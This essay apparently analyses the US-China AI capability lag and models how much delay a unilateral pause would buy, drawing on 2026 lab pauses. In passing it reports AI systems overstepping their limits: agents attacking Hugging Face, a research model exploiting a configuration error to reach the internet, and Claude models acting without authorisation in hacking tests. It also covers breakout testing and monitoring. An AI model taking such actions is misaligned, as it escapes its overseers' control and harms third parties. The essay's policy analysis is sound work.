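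Automated AI research could also widen the gap if the leaders' models speed up their research more than the followers' models do. OpenAI said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But in September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration.

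Anthropic's test looks for a doubling in the rate of progress, so it would still come out negative if automation made a lab's progress 50% faster, yet a six-month lag would grow from 7 ECI points to 10.5. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 25% faster than the earlier trend, but the scale of Astra's training run could explain this without automation. The run was OpenAI's largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips. Followers can also use AI in their research, including open-weight models that are nearly as good as the leaders' at coding. The evidence so far doesn't show that automated research is widening the gap, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

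Better measurements may reduce this uncertainty. In December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* noted that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It could show a change in the pace of pre-training progress, but it would miss improvements from later training.

### Plausible ranges

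For the leading Chinese companies, six months is still a sensible starting estimate of the lag in general ability. Unreleased American models and training for public tests both suggest that the lag is longer, perhaps by one or two months each. Faulty hosting, weak prompts and lucky scores by closed models suggest that it is slightly shorter, as do the quick results of K3 and K3.1 Pro. Even DeepSeek, which has an incentive to make its models look good, put V4 three to six months behind at release. A range of five to nine months allows for most of these factors.

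The measured column below compares models that outsiders could test. The judged column estimates the lag behind the best models inside the frontier labs. Its ranges are wider where there are few measurements, and the entries without any measurement are little more than informed guesses.

| Group | Capability | Measured lag (months) | Plausible lag (months, judged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese companies | General benchmarks | 4–8 | 5–9 |
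| Leading Chinese companies | Familiar coding tasks | 1–3 | 2–5 |
| Leading Chinese companies | Hacking | 4–7 | 5–9 |
| Leading Chinese companies | Unfamiliar problems (private tests) | 8–10 | 7–12 |
| Leading Chinese companies | Long, varied real work | none | 6–12 |
| Independent developers, own models | General ability | 15–18 (one model, one science test) | 12–24 |
| Independent developers, own models | Hacking | none | 12–30 |
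| Anyone with one gaming card, downloaded models | General benchmarks | about 11 (one model) | 9–15 |
| Governments outside the US and China, own models | General ability | 9–14 (strongest programme only) | 9–27 |
| Chinese government, using companies' models | General ability | none | 4–9 |
| US government, using labs' models | General ability | none | 0–2 |

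## How much delay would a unilateral pause buy?

A unilateral pause is a halt or slowdown in AI development by one lab or country while others continue. A common argument is that a leader six months ahead can give up at most six months of progress. In the passage that Qian quotes, Amodei warns that beyond this point "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September 2026, saying the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Taken alone, though, a Chinese refusal doesn't rule out a short American pause, because it only limits how long the pause can last.

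The six-month limit assumes that followers keep their pace, that their pace doesn't depend on the leader, and that the leader resumes no faster than it moved before. All three assumptions are doubtful, and an error in the second could change the answer a lot.

### A model of the pause

Suppose the leader starts L months ahead, counted in months of progress at its normal pace. It slows to a fraction f of that pace, so f = 0 is a full stop and f = 0.5 is half speed. The follower moves at s times the leader's normal pace. The gap then shrinks by s − f months every month, and if s is greater than f, the follower draws level after

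T = L / (s − f)

In that time the leader makes fT months of progress instead of T. The delay is the difference:

D = (1 − f)T = L(1 − f) / (s − f)

When s = 1, the two brackets cancel and D = L. A leader with a six-month lead can then stop for six months or work at half speed for a year, giving up six months of progress either way. The table shows how the result changes for L = 6 when the follower is faster or slower.

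| Follower's pace (s) | Full stop: months until level (same as the delay) | Half speed: months until level | Half speed: delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 12 | never | no limit |

Most of the debate about the lag is over L, but raising L from six months to seven adds only one month of delay when s = 1. If L is six months and the leader slows to half speed, lowering s from 1 to 0.8 adds four months. As s approaches f, the delay grows without limit because the follower barely gains on the leader.

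If labs stop completely, the delay equals the forward-looking lag, which can be longer than the backward-looking lag that most publications report. If every American lab had stopped when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Moonshot had stayed on the trend that scaling01 projected, Moonshot could have taken more than eight months to catch up.

The leader also doesn't regain its lost lead just by resuming work. If s = 1 and the leader stops for two months this year, it has four months left for all later pauses, unless it pulls ahead again.

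The third premise matters when the pause ends. A lab that stops training can still buy chips, run small experiments and collect ideas, so it may move faster for a while after it resumes. Suppose it stops for six months and then works at 1.5 times its normal pace for the next six. It regains three months of progress, which cuts the net delay from six months to three. It would also be three months ahead of a follower that had caught up by the end of the pause and kept its normal pace. A fast restart therefore helps a lab that is worried about its position, but in this example it also halves the time by which the pause delays dangerous capabilities.

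### Would the followers slow down too?

On broad sets of benchmarks, the lag has stayed roughly flat since 2024, so s has averaged about 1. But followers kept that pace while they had better models to learn from. If the leaders stopped releasing models, followers would have no newer outputs to distil and fewer ideas to copy.

They would also lose the proof that an approach works. Before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's o1-preview had shown that training a model to reason at length improves its results. Without that demonstration, DeepSeek would have had to use scarce chips on a method that might have failed, and it would probably have tried several others as well.

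Followers don't depend on the leader for engineers or chips, though export controls limit the chips they can get. A pause wouldn't relax those limits, and Qian doubts that China's plentiful electricity or any movement of researchers would make up for them during a slowdown. So s is unlikely to rise far above 1, although a long pause could speed followers up somewhat by sending them customers and investors.

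No one seems to have measured how fast followers would move without a leader. The closest substitutes are an estimate from inside DeepSeek of the effect of losing distillation, and one from ChinaTalk of the effect of losing everything China gains by following the United States closely. Both roughly double the lag. If followers needed twice as long to cover the same ground, s would be 0.5, and they would take a year to catch up with a leader that stopped completely with a six-month lead. If they instead lost about six months once and then returned to their normal pace, they would still take about a year to catch up.

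A slowdown gives followers more to copy than a full stop does, so s should depend on f. The simplest assumption is that followers could keep a pace a with no moving leader and gain the rest in proportion to the leader's pace:

s = a + (1 − a)f

Then s − f = a(1 − f), and the delay becomes

D = L / a

Under this assumption, the delay no longer depends on f. With L = 6 and a = 0.8, the follower catches up after 7.5 months if the leader stops completely. If the leader continues at half speed, the follower moves at 0.9 of the normal pace and catches up after 15 months, so the delay is again 7.5 months. The table's ten-month delay for half speed and s = 0.8 would require a = 0.6, meaning that the follower depends on the leader for 40% of its pace. The table therefore probably overstates how effective a long slowdown is.

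Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment. A six-month lead would give one extra year only if a were 0.5. Two years would require a = 0.25, which is more dependence than either estimate suggests.

AI's role in AI research could also lower s. Amodei thinks progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models help to build their successors. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, METR reported in November that AI assistance made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If followers had no such help, they would be moving at about half the leader's pace even without slowing down, and six months of the leader's progress would take them about a year. But followers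 have their own coding agents, and the flat lag of recent years shows no sign of such a large difference, though it may be too early for one to appear.

### Stopping training or stopping releases

If a lab stops training but keeps selling its existing models, followers lose little at first. They are still six months behind the leader's best released model, and until they catch up they can query it, study its behaviour and read whatever the lab has published about it. Their pace would probably stay near 1 for most of those six months, so they would draw level about six months after the full stop, not twelve.

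The followers' dependence would start to matter after that. Suppose they reach the leader's level after six months and continue at half the old pace. A year later, they are ahead of the paused leader by six months of progress at the old pace, and the best model in the world is a year behind where it would have been without the pause. A leader that cared mainly about the delay might accept this, since followers would overtake it slowly, but one that cared mainly about staying in front would have to resume at month six or soon after.

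The opposite case is a lab that keeps training but stops releasing. Its progress continues at f = 1, so development isn't delayed, and its lead grows if followers slow down. At s = 0.8, a six-month lead becomes 8.4 months after a year. On public leaderboards, however, the lag would shrink towards zero as followers caught up with the lab's last released model, even while the real lag grew.

Holding a model back delays when customers, including malicious ones, can use it. That helps against attacks by outsiders, but it wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, which happened during the company's own tests. The delay may also be short, as it was when GPT-5.5 brought many of Mythos Preview's skills to the public within weeks.

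A leader would slow its followers most by both stopping training and withdrawing its existing models. No company is likely to do this, since it would lose its income, and followers could still train on outputs they had already saved. Labs can get some of the same effect by cutting off only the users who copy their models. OpenAI's *Security* page lists one such operation, against a coordinated distillation campaign, on 30 September 2026.

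### One lab or one country

The six-month figure is the gap between American and Chinese companies. The leading American labs are much closer to each other. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time a model held it was about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure includes cases where a lab replaced its own leading model, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5, so it doesn't quite measure one lab's lead over the next. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the lead passed from one lab to another. For a pause, the time a rival lab took to beat each leader's score is more useful. The waits below come from the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's table.

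| Leading model | Released | First model from another lab to score higher | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 103 days |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
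| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 days |

The median wait is about two months. Several of these changes in the lead rest on differences of less than a point, and Epoch AI notes that some leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. But the first Chinese model in the table to pass GPT-5 was Zhipu's GLM-5.1, eight months after GPT-5's release. By mid-June 2026, no Chinese model in the table had passed Gemini 3 Pro, which was then seven months old.

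With L = 2 and s = 1, a lab that stops completely delays the frontier by two months, however long the pause lasts. If it stops for a year, it ends up ten months behind its rivals, but the best model is still only two months late. If another lab is already level, perhaps with a model it hasn't released, the pause doesn't delay the frontier at all. Rivals would have little reason to slow down, since they do their own research and can still learn from each other. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies acknowledged this problem in a petition, where they blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

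A pause by the whole United States would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The relevant followers would then be Chinese, and L would be about six months. L also depends on when the pause starts. Epoch AI found that the Chinese lag has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, so the same pause could produce more than three times as much delay in one year as in another.

A national pause would also slow followers more than a pause by one lab. If only one lab stopped, Chinese companies could copy the others and their pace would hardly change, but if all the American labs stopped, they would have nothing newer to copy once they had matched the last American model. A full national stop might therefore delay followers by six to twelve months, though twelve months would require them to lose most of their access to American models from the start. For a single lab's pause,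 a fair guess is two months, and quite possibly there would be no delay at all.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. None of the pauses stopped a whole lab.

| Lab | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | two weeks; the largest planned run was on hold for longer | smaller training runs and evaluations |
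| Anthropic, summer | high-risk reinforcement learning environments and outside hacking tests | several weeks for the environments | other training |
| OpenAI, September | training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | sale of existing models |
| Anthropic, from November | pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models | at least six weeks for pretraining; no announced end for releases | safety work and sale of existing models |

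In its first pause, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the runs resume one by one under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the two-week halt covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some aspects of training while smaller-scale work continued.

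The rest of OpenAI's research seems to have continued at its usual speed or faster. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI linked the rise to its coding agents and to more computing power. In the model's terms, the company's overall f was probably much closer to 1 than to 0, even during the two weeks.

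Some of the new safeguards slow OpenAI permanently. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the inference being monitored. Outsiders don't know how much this slows the company overall, but if it reduced OpenAI's pace by 10%, the delay would reach 1.2 months after a year, and a rival two months behind would need 20 months to catch up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new requirements for safety evidence also slow releases.

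OpenAI's September pause in training began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which delayed that model's release but did not stop research on its successors.

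Anthropic's summer measures were similar in scale. The company halted its high-risk training environments after Claude models took unauthorised actions in hacking tests. According to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

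The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is longer, and no incident prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and reassigned technical staff to security and alignment. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as calling a stop or pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so he evidently regards the six weeks as a slowdown rather than a pause.

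Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can help develop later ones. UNN notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait delays progress by less than its full length because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 10% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait would set research back by a little over one day, and a 90-day wait by about eight. The delay would be much longer if each new model were a much better researcher than the last, which is the situation Amodei wants to guard against.

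### Did rivals gain anything?

Published scores do not show that they gained ground. Axios reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the first pause. In October the model scored 169 on the ECI, about eight points above the best score in Epoch AI's June table. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index in late November, after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had also led in June, before any of these pauses.

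Chinese companies didn't visibly close the gap either. On similar measures, their best open-weight model was about three months behind in both June and early December. But the crackdown on distillation and the new limits on rented chips could have prevented them from catching up.

The two American labs' pauses also overlapped in the summer, so neither clearly shows what happens when one lab stops while its main rival continues. Any model a rival released in August or September was probably in training before the pauses began. A rival that tried to take advantage of the pauses by buying more chips or starting a larger run would have needed months to produce a better model.

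It isn't clear how much the pause delayed OpenAI's models. The company says its research was delayed, but it hasn't said publicly when Astra would otherwise have come out. If hacking tests or safeguards were already holding up the release, pausing some of the training for two weeks may have delayed it by less than two weeks.

These cases also provide almost no evidence about s, because both labs kept selling their existing models, so followers had as much to copy as before, and other new models appeared within weeks. To learn how followers fare without a leader, we would need several labs to pause for long enough that followers ran out of better models to learn from.

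The pauses were in any case too short to show up in the index. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier, two weeks would have set OpenAI back about 0.5 points and 11 days about 0.4, even if all work there had stopped. Six weeks of lost progress at Anthropic would amount to about 1.6 points. Even for a well-tested model, OpenAI's o1, the 90% interval is almost three points wide, equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress.

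## Does a short lead rule out pausing alone?

No lab or country has paused long enough to show how its rivals would respond, so arguments about pausing alone are mostly based on the size of the lead. People disagree about whether a six-month lead is enough, whether the lead should be measured in months, and whether a pause becomes pointless once rivals catch up.

### Spending the lead

The best-known case for treating the lead as a limit on slowing down is Amodei's essay of September 2026. It proposes pacing development rather than halting it. Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators confirming that this has been done. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced systems go wrong. He considers current models worth studying, and he fears that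 within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

If every American lab stopped for the length of a six-month lead, that danger would arrive in 12 to 18 months instead. But the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for is two to four times the lead. His plan therefore relies on several other things:

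- Regulation would have to cover all American frontier labs, including those unwilling to slow down voluntarily. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls this the most effective method of pacing.
- Labs in democratic countries would need an antitrust waiver before they could agree on limits, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*
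- The United States would restrict chips and chipmaking equipment, guard against model theft and act against distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with China, in four steps that run from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Coordination with China could add the most time, but it would no longer be a slowdown by one country.

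The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. These aims conflict if the lead grows because American labs speed up, but not if it grows because Chinese companies lose chips or access to American models. Qian lists faster American progress, including AI that improves itself, among the usual ways of widening the gap.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. The answers affect how long it could slow down. Amodei's main worries are AI that automates AI research and AI that attacks computer systems. Chinese companies are four to seven months behind in hacking but only one to three months behind on familiar coding tasks. If coding were the main ingredient of automated research, the United States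 could slow by only a month or two without losing its lead. But research also takes long, varied work, on which Chinese models are probably further behind, so the United States could likely slow by more than that.

Amodei's limit is about right if the relevant lag is six months and Chinese companies would keep their pace with nobody to follow. If they would slow down, it is too strict.

### When the lead belongs to one lab

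In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. But it argued that a pause by one lab, though "achievable immediately", would accomplish much less than a joint one, because it would mainly change who was in front. Dawn reports that, for Anthropic, a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced frontier labs to agree, with rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who oversees it. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic also warned that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let "the least cautious actors catch up".

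Anthropic's own policy is similar. According to Semafor, the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its nearest competitors are other American labs, which usually trail the leader by about two months. If "significant" means more than two months, Anthropic would seldom meet its own condition for pausing, however far behind China is. The six-week pretraining delay it announced in November fits within a two-month lead.

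Amodei (2026) adds an exception in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't make this promise conditional on the lead, but he leaves the judgement to the company. Fortune reports that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing the week before its June statement, at a valuation of $965 billion. This gives the company a financial incentive to conclude that stopping alone achieves little, though the short lags between labs also support that conclusion.

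### Slowing down together

Employees of the frontier labs argued for joint restraint in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter they published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

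The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Reece (2026) quotes its statement that society "may need the option to buy time". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and summarizes its argument as saying that no company or country can slow things down alone.

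OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI had already said in June that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported.

The Trump administration disagreed. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) relays a Reuters report in which President Trump stressed that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He also called fear of AI a "hoax". Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Both men treat the lead as all that matters, which leaves no room to give up any of it for safety.

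Beijing also refused, and its Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, while the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. The article gives China a sensible motive for refusing, since a slowdown that bound both countries would preserve the American lead. China is also adding power stations much faster than the United States, so it may expect its position to improve. The two governments did agree in September to set up a line for reporting AI emergencies.

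A longer lag therefore makes it easier for the United States to pause alone but gives China less reason to agree to a joint pause. If China were level with the United States, a joint pause would not leave it behind, but it would take the lead as soon as the United States paused alone. If China were three years behind, the United States could pause alone, but Beijing would have little reason to accept a joint pause. A six-month lag makes both kinds of pause difficult.

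The New Indian Express describes a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models AI development as a race between two players. Their choices depend on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these factors, both players pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In a fourth case, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat.

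In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it decides that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but not when its supply of chips is cut. If that holds outside the model, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing would do more to bring about an agreement than export controls would. Statements like Trump's also seem to do harm, because in the model, the more each side thinks the winner takes everything, the fewer the situations in which a rational player would agree to anything.

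An agreement would also need some way to detect cheating. The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which the parties couldn't reliably detect from a distance. Amodei models his proposed speed limit on self-improving AI on the SALT missile agreements. But satellites can count missiles, while a data centre looks the same from outside whether the AI running there is training its successor or answering customers.

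In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, still thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter than that. If a few months of extra safety work were enough, the United States could slow down without a deal. The argument for joint restraint therefore depends more on how long the safety work takes than on the exact length of the lag.

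### Is the lead already long enough?

In Washington in late 2026, however, several people told Qian that the United States should tighten export controls and stop distillation to get far enough ahead to feel comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far that was, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies, she concluded, the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better.

She thinks the demand for a bigger lead comes from anxiety about China's supposed advantages in other areas, three of which feed into AI progress. She gives reasons to discount each:

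- **Talent.** Even a real brain drain from the United States would be too slow to change the frontier during a slowdown.
- **Electricity.** Industry uses almost two-thirds of what China consumes, and China has less per person than the United States.
- **Data.** Surveillance records and Chinese websites are little help with post-training, which needs specialised data. China's industry for producing such data is at an early stage.

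Her case is convincing for a slowdown of several months. It is weaker for the long slowdown that Lifland describes, because several years would give China time to build power stations, train engineers and improve its own chips.

Sacks's position fits her claim that the number doesn't drive policy, since he still warned against heavy regulation after raising his estimate of the lead by three months. Yaqiu Wang and Nicholas Bequelin likewise observe in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos* that almost every serious proposal to restrain American AI companies meets the objection that it would help China. Still, it's reasonable to want a margin when the lead is so hard to measure. An official who knows that estimates run from four to nine months might reasonably plan on four. The stronger criticism is that officials haven't said how long a lead would be enough, so no measurement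 can show that the United States has reached that point.

Others argue that the lead looks short because people measure it in the wrong unit. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, says the real American advantage is in computing power, and puts the ratio of US to Chinese compute at nine to one. It estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

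Those two numbers imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. On that basis, an American lab that moved half its compute from research to safety or customers would keep a 1.75-fold advantage in research compute and still work about 1.3 times as fast as its rival. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI. If four American labs each matched the whole Chinese research effort, rather than matching it once between them, the ratio would still be 14.

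ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion from a different estimate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about half of that. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. By this reckoning, the American labs could give up half their compute and still be ahead.

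Holding models back before release could shorten the American lead even less. If distillation and similar shortcuts save Chinese companies six months, and American labs kept each new model private for six months longer, those companies would also get the outputs they train on six months later. ChinaTalk therefore argues that the United States could regulate without necessarily reaching an agreement with China.

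However, extra compute hasn't widened the American lead so far, presumably in part because followers could copy the leaders. The chip advantage is therefore worth more when copying is difficult. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Customers can still see what a model does when it edits files or runs tests, which is useful for training a rival model to write software.

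The American lead is also vulnerable to theft, and Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if a state can steal model weights or research secrets overnight. He therefore argues for slowing down, to give labs time to improve their security. He also notes that OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not be much slower overall.

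This view is right if Chinese companies, with nothing to copy, would need about a year to reach today's American frontier. If they would need only six months, the extra American chips wouldn't lengthen a full pause, although they would still help afterwards.

### Pausing even if rivals catch up

A pause could also be worthwhile for what it achieves before anyone catches up. Lifland comes closer to making this case than the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which asked all labs to pause together. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

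If China kept its pace, a three-month American pause that led to nothing would use up only half of a six-month lead. A single lab with a two-month lead would lose first place if it paused for that long, and it has no power to negotiate with a foreign government. Lifland's argument therefore supports a national pause much more strongly than a pause by one company.

The nuclear test ban is a hopeful precedent. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and the treaty followed within two months. But the two sides had been negotiating on and off for years, and each could detect a violation. An earlier informal halt had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Beijing may also doubt an American gesture that comes with tighter export controls, as it did with Amodei's essay.

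How much time a lab gains by pausing depends heavily on what it pauses. Lifland's team modelled Anthropic's November measures and found that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If developers waited 14 days before using each new model for research, throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delay would be about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work would arrive three and a half to five months later. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a lab that wants to gain time should prioritise restricting how it uses its models in research over postponing a training run.

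A developer that pauses alone might also hope that others follow its example. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors adopt them to attract staff and customers. His first pacing commitment has had a small success of this kind. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Countries might also copy each other. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects that if America on its own sets rules for releasing models, the rest of the world will sign up to them (Hindustan Times' *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*). But admitting evaluators or testing models before release is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping research,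 so neither example shows that rivals would copy a pause.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races towards more powerful AI to lead by example, which encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says that setting an example still works, though less strongly, for a company that isn't in first place. If so, a lab that lost the lead by pausing would keep some of its influence.

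Anthropic's warning about the least cautious actors is harder to answer. Suppose the leader would cause a catastrophe with probability p if it built a dangerously capable model first, and a less careful rival would do so with probability q. The leader pauses, publishes safety research that cuts the rival's risk by a fraction r, and loses the race. The pause has still made the world safer if q(1 − r) < p, or

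r > 1 − p/q

If the leader pauses for so long that a rival finishes first, the safety research done during the pause has to make up for any extra danger from the rival. Any useful research is enough if the rival is equally careful, but if the rival is twice as dangerous, the research has to halve the rival's risk. If the leader resumes in time to finish first, the research only has to reduce the leader's own risk. A pause shorter than the lag is therefore much safer than a longer one, unless the longer one also brings an agreement closer.

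If one lab pauses alone, the first company to catch up will usually be American. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both took unauthorised actions in tests in 2026, so the two companies may be about equally careful, in which case losing the lead would do little harm. If the whole United States pauses, the first to catch up will be a Chinese company. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush their models out, and most of them publish weights, which can't be recalled. A national pause could last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, compared with two months for a single lab, but letting it run too long would do more harm.
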